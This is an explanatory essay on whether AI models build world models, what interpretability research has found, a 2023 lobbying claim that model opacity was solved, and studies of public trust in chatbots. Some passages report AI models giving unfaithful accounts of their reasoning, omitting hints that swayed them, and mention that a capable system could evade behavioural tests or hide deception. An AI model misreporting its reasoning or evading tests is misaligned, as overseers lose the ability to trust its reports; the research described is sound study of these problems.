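The gravitational force between two bodies grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance *r* between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also gets from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravity. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

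They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they instead gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

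In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa's group had encoded the data. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Tokens start with random representations, so those of neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those of distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. A network that cannot represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

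Liu's group used ordinary coordinates instead and added small errors to the training data so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.998, but scored only about 0.9 for the force. With two positions, it scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

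Newton's mechanics explains why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which comes from the force, bends that path. A network given only two positions must compute something like the force to predict the next one, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and extend it, which produced more accurate predictions over long periods.

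Liu's group used probes and did not intervene on the network, so they showed that the information was present but did not directly show that the network used it. Their result still undermines any general claim that such networks cannot represent Newton's forces. It also supports the narrower finding by Vafa and colleagues that excellent predictions do not prove that a network has grasped the underlying law.

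The 2025 paper also studied Othello. When its networks had to reproduce the whole board, they often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged, as if they had kept only the information needed to predict moves. This can be reconciled with the 2022 experiment, because an error rate of 1.7% per square comes to about one wrong square per board, so a quite accurate representation can still give many imperfect boards. The partial board also helped with new tasks. Earlier training on Othello moves raised a network's accuracy in judging which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%.

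### Evidence from large general models

These tests are much harder to run on the models behind chatbots. Nobody can list every state of the world that ordinary text describes, and outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of most leading commercial models. There is therefore less evidence for or against world models in these systems.

Some of the strongest sceptical evidence comes from a small experiment in the same 2025 paper. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law of gravitation must appear many times in the models' training text. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since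 released much stronger models.

An older test on language found a similar gap. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every one whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, they also allow the same further clues, but GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating such pairs alike.

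The most direct evidence that language models form world models comes from worlds that researchers invent for the test, which a model cannot have memorised. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt contains a sequence of fruit names that traces a random walk through a hidden network. The model has to infer the network's connections and then use them for a different task. Earlier in 2026, Michael Lepori and colleagues had found that language models can form representations of such worlds from a prompt but struggle to use them. The newer study tested for these representations by both probing and intervention, and found that worked examples in the prompt lead models to use them.

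A general model may therefore have a usable representation but use it for only some of its answers. This fits Beckmann and colleagues' suggestion that researchers ask what a model represents and when it uses that representation reliably, instead of whether it "has a world model". For the public, this means that a chatbot that makes a mistake about a family tree, for example, may still have a representation of the family.

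### Checking a proof and understanding it

Gupta and Pruthi's *Beyond World Models* uses the domino computer and mathematical proofs to argue that a world model can fall short of understanding. A world model of a proof would track each statement and check that the next one follows. Gupta and Pruthi call this verification, and argue that understanding a proof requires more.

One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose a finite list contained every prime. The product of all the primes on the list, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

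A reader can check every step of Euclid's proof without knowing why he multiplied the primes and added 1. Someone who understands the proof knows that he chose this number because no prime on the list can divide it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and that until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi add that someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why it was natural to try, and outline the overall strategy.

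Gupta and Pruthi allow that AI might understand by other means. Researchers could test a language model for the abilities they list by asking it to demonstrate them. A good outline would not be conclusive, because the model's training text might contain a similar one. A proof that nobody had found before would be a better test.

### What new proofs rule out

AI has now helped to produce such proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in such proofs endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In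 October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported an AI proof of a weaker form.

These results rule out the claim that AI can only copy. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so no training text contained a proof. The same fact counts against the belief, common in polls, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. It is compatible with the milder claim that models recombine ideas from their training text. Mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, and a new combination that settles a 167-year-old question is more than a copy.

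Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which looks more like a sense of where the proof was going than like step-by-step checking. But this is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

The proof also does not show that a model's unchecked answers are reliable. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). People then only need to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Such a checker can reject any number of failed attempts before one succeeds. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash has no comparable way to check the answer.

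Because the Riemann proof has been verified, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but most cannot yet say why. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians' understanding may improve, since human experts have already worked through the proof of the weaker form. We cannot tell from a correct proof whether Claude grasps why the hypothesis is true, just as researchers could not tell from valid taxi routes what map was inside the network.

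### What the public can be right or wrong about

The experiments and proofs settle some common statements about AI and leave others open:

| Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It can only repeat what it was trained on." | False | It helped to prove a theorem that nobody had proved |
| "Predicting the next word can never produce a model of anything." | False | The Othello network built a board and used it |
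| "It gets the answers right, so it must have an accurate picture of the world." | False | The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions from a bad map |
| "It made a silly mistake, so there is nothing behind its answers." | False | The network trained on random routes had a good map and lost its place |
| "It can do a task well and then fail when the task changes slightly." | True | Replacing 10% of turns cut valid routes from 99% to 8% |
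| "AI can help to discover new mathematics." | True | Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| "Chatbots have a reliable model of the everyday world." | Undecided | Tests of large models cover only a few narrow worlds |
| "AI will find the laws of nature if we give it enough data." | Undecided | Results on orbits depended on how researchers set up the network |
| "It understands what it is doing." | Undecided | Experts disagree about what would count, and a world model may not be enough |

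## What is known of models' inner workings, and what lawmakers were told

The probes that found a board inside the Othello network each test for one fact, which researchers must choose beforehand. With a chatbot, they often do not know what to look for. If it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, it may have stored a false fact, confused two drugs or misread the question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a more general approach, in which researchers take the network apart into components, work out what each one does, and check whether that description is right.

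### Finding features

The obvious components are neurons, the network's individual units of calculation. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a type of programming error. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of features:

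internal activity = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + error

Each *d* is the pattern for one feature, each *a* is the strength of that feature at a given moment, and the error is the activity the features leave unexplained. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a small share of the features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On that uncertain estimate, 30 million would be at most 3% of Claude 3 Sonnet's features.

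Even incomplete labels can help find a fault. In 2024 many chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an explainer from campaigners who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, describes how the research lab Transluce investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron and had trained another model to summarise the results as English labels. When Llama gave the wrong answer, some of its most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and Bible verses, Llama answered correctly.

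Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the campaigners, praised the demonstration but noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could explain exactly what every number in it meant. Transluce had rough labels for many neurons but had not fully explained any of them.

### Following one answer

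In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. They built a copy of the model in which readable features replaced some of the original components, drew a diagram of which features influenced which, and then altered features in the original model to check the diagram.

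In one test, the researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore worked out the state as a step toward the answer, though it wrote only the city.

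Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, most of which were short and simple, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they can explain. Even a successful diagram captures only part of the computation, and a person may need hours to understand it. A company that uses this method can sometimes explain an answer after the fact, but it cannot promise to explain every answer a customer asks about.

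### Asking the model

A chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe what it actually did. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found that it used two paths at once, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, so it would be likely to give this explanation whatever happened inside the network.

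Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may be an incomplete record of the computation behind the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a complete account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

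Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may no longer hold. The models could also use the hint without writing it down. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, those steps may be a better guide to how the model reached its answer. Still, a fluent explanation does not establish why a model gave an answer, and a reader usually cannot tell a faithful explanation from an invented one.

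### "Resolved"

In 2023, before any of this work on tracing answers, lawmakers in two countries read that the problem of understanding models' inner workings had been solved. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and within days the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent him an open letter objecting to it. The Press Herald reported that the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify had signed the letter. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; the programmer John Carmack; and the economist Tyler Cowen.

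The letter acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm did not specify which advancements. It made the same claim in written evidence to the House of Lords, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated it to the US Senate. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a forum on 6 December, says that the industry has "now solved this problem".

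Casado's argument about open-source AI depended on the claim. He compared open source to peer review, in which thousands of people read the code and find its flaws, and concluded that this scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". The comparison suits ordinary software, because people wrote every line and other people can read it. But much of what matters in an open model is in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Publishing them does not allow the kind of review Casado described unless someone can tell what those numbers do.

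Andreessen Horowitz could have argued for open models without the false claim, because publishing weights has other benefits. For example, Transluce could look inside Llama only because Meta had released its weights. In July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz signed another letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which makes a more careful case. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the letter says that open models let many researchers "examine their behavior" and identify vulnerabilities. Researchers can do both without being able to explain the weights.

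Interpretability researchers rejected the 2023 claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people do not understand how neural networks work. More than 20 researchers from companies, universities and independent labs put their names to the list of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025.

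Some of the people behind the claim also admitted it was wrong. Casado did so when pressed, and Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. According to Lovely's article, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after retracting it.

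The article calls the claim a lie, but Carmack's explanation suggests he was careless, and Casado's retraction does not show what he believed in 2023. A legislator who relied on the letter would have been misinformed whether the claim was a lie or a careless mistake.

### What the House of Lords did with the claim

The Lords committee was holding an inquiry into what Britain should do about language models over the next one to three years, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Much of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* matches the Senate statement with the country changed. Casado told senators that America's AI endeavours were "intertwined with our democratic fabric", and the Lords received nearly the same sentence about the United Kingdom. Reusing text this way is normal in lobbying, but it means one unchecked sentence can reach several legislatures.

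The committee did not accept the claim in its own description of the technology. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), citing Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence, explains that people call these models black boxes because it is not always possible to trace how an input leads to an output, though work to improve this was under way. The committee also gave the difficulty of interpreting models as one reason for questioning how soon they should be used in areas such as critical national infrastructure.

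The committee did cite Andreessen Horowitz on other subjects: competition with countries that do not share British values, the dangers of a concentrated market, and the risk that large AI companies would use speculative fears to win protection from competitors. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and the Open Markets Institute gave similar warnings about large companies' influence on regulation. The committee recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The firm may have had some influence on that recommendation, but this was a question of policy, and the firm was one of several sources the committee heard on it.

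The committee was well placed to notice a false technical claim. It heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and had the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as its adviser. It also warned that, without such help, officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow pool of industry experts. A legislator's office that received only the letter would have been in that position.

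### An error from an interested party

This claim came from a firm that describes itself, in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers, and it supported an argument against regulating them. Casado has been frank about this interest. Fortune (2024) reported that he told an audience in December 2024 that a venture capitalist has "clearly" got a bias. The people who made the claim invest in AI or build it, so public ignorance does not explain their error, and an AI literacy course for voters would not have reached them. Nor did the claim grow out of long experience of the kind that Cumbrian farmers had with sheep.

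Wynne found that farmers asked, among other things, whom experts work for. That question would have given lawmakers a reason to check the claim. But the critics had interests too. Nanda works for a company that sells closed models, and Yudkowsky campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. Their correction is more credible than the original claim because researchers at rival companies agreed with it, published results support it, and signatories conceded the point with nothing obvious to gain.

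It is harder to check who has an interest in a claim once other people repeat it. *Lies and deception* describes a case from 2024, when Andreessen Horowitz was fighting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The firm said that the bill's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down versions of a model that had left their control. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose start-up the firm had invested in, made a similar claim to the firm's in an opinion article. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi in a letter. Someone who read only that letter would not have known that an investor had been making the argument.

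### "Unexplainable"

The opposite claim is that nobody knows how AI works. Amodei comes close to it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that people outside the field are surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own creations. A year earlier, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge AI poses and said that the reasoning behind some systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable".

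This is much nearer the truth than "resolved", but it leaves out what developers do know. They know the training procedure and the value of every weight, and they have partly traced how models produce some answers. They lack an explanation at a useful level of detail. Yudkowsky and his co-author compare this to the differential in a car, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The laws of physics govern every atom in it, but understanding how it works requires an explanation of the gears.

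Amodei and the Commons committee also disagree about whether this ignorance will last. Amodei treats it as temporary and wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The committee recommended accepting that some models "are and will remain unexplainable". The partial explanations published the following year are a reason to doubt so strong a forecast.

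Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, is less hopeful than Amodei. Interpretability methods make mistakes, and researchers usually have no answer key to check them against. Finding no signs of deception in a model also does not prove that there is none. Nanda still wants companies to use these methods as one safeguard among several, because behavioural tests also have weaknesses.

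### Rules on explanation and testing

A lawmaker who believed either claim could write a rule that does not work:

| Belief about models | What it suggests for explanation | What it suggests for testing |
|---|---|---|
| The black box is solved | Require the true reason for any answer | Let inspection of the model replace many tests |
| Nobody will ever explain them | Drop the duty to explain, or ban models wherever the law demands reasons | Rely on tests of outputs alone |
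| Researchers can explain some answers in part | Demand reasons only from systems that can supply them | Test outputs and use internal evidence as an extra check |

Andreessen Horowitz used the first belief to argue for less regulation, but it would have justified a stricter duty to explain decisions. If the problem were solved, a bank that used a language model to refuse loans would have no excuse for not giving the reason.

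Mortgages are one of Amodei's examples, since US lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected. He calls the opacity of AI systems "literally a legal blocker" to such uses. A lender might try to get around this by having the model write the explanation, but the letter could be as plausible and as wrong as Claude's account of carrying the 1. Instead, the model could gather the paperwork while the lender makes the decision using a scoring formula that staff can read. A rule requiring lenders to disclose the actual basis of a decision would allow this arrangement but not the first.

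The Commons committee preferred to test what models produce. Its chair, Greg Clark, argued in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the press notice for the report, that biases may not be detectable in how a model is built, so testers should look for unacceptable results. This is sensible, and regulators can do it without waiting for interpretability to improve. But tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a mistake. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies:

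(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Even if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A system with that rate that handles a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times daily. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones and the model behaves the same way in both settings. Nanda warns that a sufficiently capable system could evade tests of its behaviour.

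Looking inside the model can make testing more efficient. After Llama failed on 9.9 and 9.11, a tester who saw the activity linked to dates and Bible verses could try other pairs of numbers that look like dates or verses, and would probably find more errors sooner than a tester who saw only the wrong answer.

Either kind of testing requires access to the model. Reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute had struggled to get models before their release concerned the Commons committee, which wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access. The committee also noted that "appropriate transparency and explainability" was one of the government's five principles for AI regulation. Companies that use language models can provide records of how they trained and tested a system and where it is known to fail, but they cannot comply if regulators read that principle as requiring the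 reason behind every answer.

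## Whether explaining a model changes how people trust it

A company can explain in general terms how a language model works, even if it cannot explain every answer its chatbot gives. The deficit model predicts that people who receive such an explanation will view the technology more favourably. Supporters of AI literacy courses often hope instead that people will learn when to trust a chatbot and when to check it. Researchers can test both ideas by giving an explanation to some people and not others.

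The result depends on what they measure. Stated trust is how far people say they trust a chatbot, and reliance is whether they act on its answers. Neither shows whether they rely on the right answers. Suppose people answer a question with two possible answers, see which one a chatbot chose, and may then switch. Over many questions:

change in accuracy = share switched from wrong to right − share switched from right to wrong

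Accepting every answer from a chatbot usually helps a user if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't help if the chatbot is no more accurate than the user, however much trust the user reports.

### Stated trust today

Most British adults say they trust chatbots at least somewhat. In a December 2025 survey of 2,002 people, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), 71% trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat on public services, 70% on climate change, 69% on legal matters, 67% on health and 63% on elections, but only 38% on personal relationships. Between 10% and 24%, depending on the topic, trusted chatbots "very much". On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts and online search, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

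Regular use predicted trust far better than age, gender, education or politics. Depending on the topic, the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else. For example, if half of everyone else trusted chatbots on a topic, odds four times as high would mean that 80% of regular users did. This fits the contextual model's emphasis on experience. But trust may also lead to use, since people who expect good answers have more reason to use a chatbot.

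These figures probably overstate trust in the country as a whole. The participants came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey for the BBC. Stated trust also depends on the question. Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* that only 18% of 514 adults in Denmark agreed that they could trust generative AI, while 39% chose the middle of the scale. The Danish survey dates from 2024, but it also, unlike the British one, offered a midpoint.

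### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an explanation, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with no background in computing to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video was under five minutes long and included the same introduction to how language models learn from data. The videos differed in only one section, which presented models as machines (explaining how they produce text), as tools (describing the tasks they suit) or as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated to what extent they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

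| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised mental-state attribution by only about a third of a point overall. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating the script.

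The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they were already close to the minimum among people who had not seen the companion video. Ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further, but an explanation of how models produce text did not lower them. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found no effect on 529 people from humanlike or computational metaphors in news stories. Explaining the mechanism may therefore do little to change people's views on whether a chatbot thinks, and it is unclear whether it should, since researchers themselves disagree.

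Seeing more of a mind in the model was not associated with trusting it more. Stated trust in models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the machine and no-video groups in between.

The best evidence for the deficit model is how people felt. The machine group felt more positive about language models than the group that saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). But watching a video also made people more certain of their ratings of models' mental capacities, even though the three videos described models differently, so this added certainty doesn't show that they had learned the truth.

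### Acting on the answers

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model. The researchers made half of the responses wrong and, independently, half of them self-contradictory. One response said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had banned all diving there, then that tour companies offered dives.

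The companion video again raised mental-state attribution, but none of the videos changed how much participants relied on Theta overall. Their answers matched Theta's 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video.

The machine video did reduce agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 87% to 57% in the machine group. This supports a modest version of the deficit model, in which people who have just learned how the machine works are less willing to follow a visibly faulty answer.

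That caution would not have improved anyone's average score, even if they had rejected every contradictory response, because half of those responses gave the right answer. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of a mistake than it was in the experiment.

The agreement rates also give an estimate of how well participants did overall. They matched Theta's answer 70.7% of the time when it was right and 79.7% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With two possible answers, matching a wrong answer means being wrong, so:

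accuracy ≈ ½ × 70.7% + ½ × (100% − 79.7%) ≈ 45.5%

Participants did slightly worse than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, and some participants probably started with false beliefs that Theta's wrong answers confirmed. Knowing how models work would not have helped much. One internally consistent response included the false claims that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs and that echidnas do not. Nothing in the text reveals the mistake, so a reader has to know about echidnas or look them up.

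Using Theta also changed what some people believed. In the companion group, people who rated models' cognitive capacities after using Theta to answer the questions gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them beforehand. In the tool group the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. A few minutes with an unreliable system may therefore have undone part of the companion video's effect, which would be consistent with the contextual model. The evidence is tentative, because the change was not significant when the researchers analysed all the video groups together.

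### Ten answers instead of one

Another way to explain a model is to show people how it behaves. The same prompt can produce different answers, but a chatbot usually displays only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether seeing ten answers would make people trust a model less and find it less humanlike. Nineteen people from one university, nearly all graduate students, each considered a single question under three conditions: one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour.

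The number of answers had no significant effect on ratings of trust or human-likeness. With 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, so the interviews are more informative than the ratings.

Some participants worked on a puzzle about three unrelated women. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Which woman has an elder brother? The correct answer is Clarissa. The paper reproduces a set of ten answers, eight of which begin by naming Keira. One participant said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, but that several different ones showed that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

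Other participants drew the opposite conclusion when the answers varied. One thought the differences showed how knowledgeable the model was. Two found them humanlike, one because a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the reply. When ten answers about the density of Jupiter agreed, another participant inferred that the model might be using "a reliable source or database", much like the 45% of Americans who chose the database answer in the Searchlight poll.

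So a demonstration meant to show that the machine predicts text strengthened one person's belief in a database. This is a small piece of evidence for the contextual model, since people interpreted what they saw through ideas they already had. Agreement between answers is also an unsafe guide, because anyone who went by the majority of the puzzle's ten opening sentences would have chosen Keira.

### Minds, competence and advice

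Many people worry that users who think a chatbot is conscious will follow its advice too readily. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested this on 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for 20 other mental states.

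People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). A survey that measured only stated trust would therefore have misidentified the people most likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence were a much better predictor of reliance. People who rated it 10 points higher for abilities such as memory and reasoning accepted about 3 percentage points more of the advice that contradicted them, while people who attributed more feelings to it, such as happiness or fear, accepted less.

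Taking the advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. The advice was about as accurate as the participants, at 62.5%. When two equally accurate judges disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching does not help on average. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, and those who received better advice did not accept significantly more of it.

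To rely on a chatbot well, people have to know how its accuracy on a particular task compares with their own. They do not learn this from a lecture on consciousness or token prediction.

People form an impression of a chatbot's ability partly from how it behaves. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions.

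| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on stated trust | Effect on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 points | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 points | +1.31 points |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Its standardised effect on trust was 0.72, while warmth's standardised effect on human-likeness was 0.40. For the other 57 participants, the researchers varied empathy. Participants trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood the user's state of mind. When it appeared to share the user's feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it more.

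These results favour the contextual model, because trust changed with people's experience of the chatbot even though nobody had explained how it worked. This resembles how Wynne's sheep farmers judged experts, by first asking whether their knowledge worked. But Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings, so they cannot say whether the chatbot deserved the trust.

### Knowing more and wanting AI less

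If understanding AI made people favour it, those who know most about it should be the keenest to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four polls in which between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

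When the researchers gave people multiple-choice tests about AI, they mostly found the reverse. The last column below gives their regression results as correlations. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher were less receptive.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
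| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks | −0.19 |

A comparison of 27 countries showed a link in the same direction, but it weakened when the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

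Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense that AI is magical. People with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry" and to feel awe at it. The same people rated AI as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more, so their eagerness to use it did not reflect a general confidence in AI.

The pattern also depended on the task. In a final study of 1,006 people, half considered work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer on the test lowered their preference for AI by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The other half considered work such as checking the outlet's sources, and each extra correct answer raised their preference for AI by 0.08 points.

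These findings count against the simple deficit model. They are consistent with the idea that knowledge helps people tell suitable tasks from unsuitable ones, but the studies did not check how well AI performed the tasks. A language model can invent a source, for example, so it may be less suited to source-checking than it appears.

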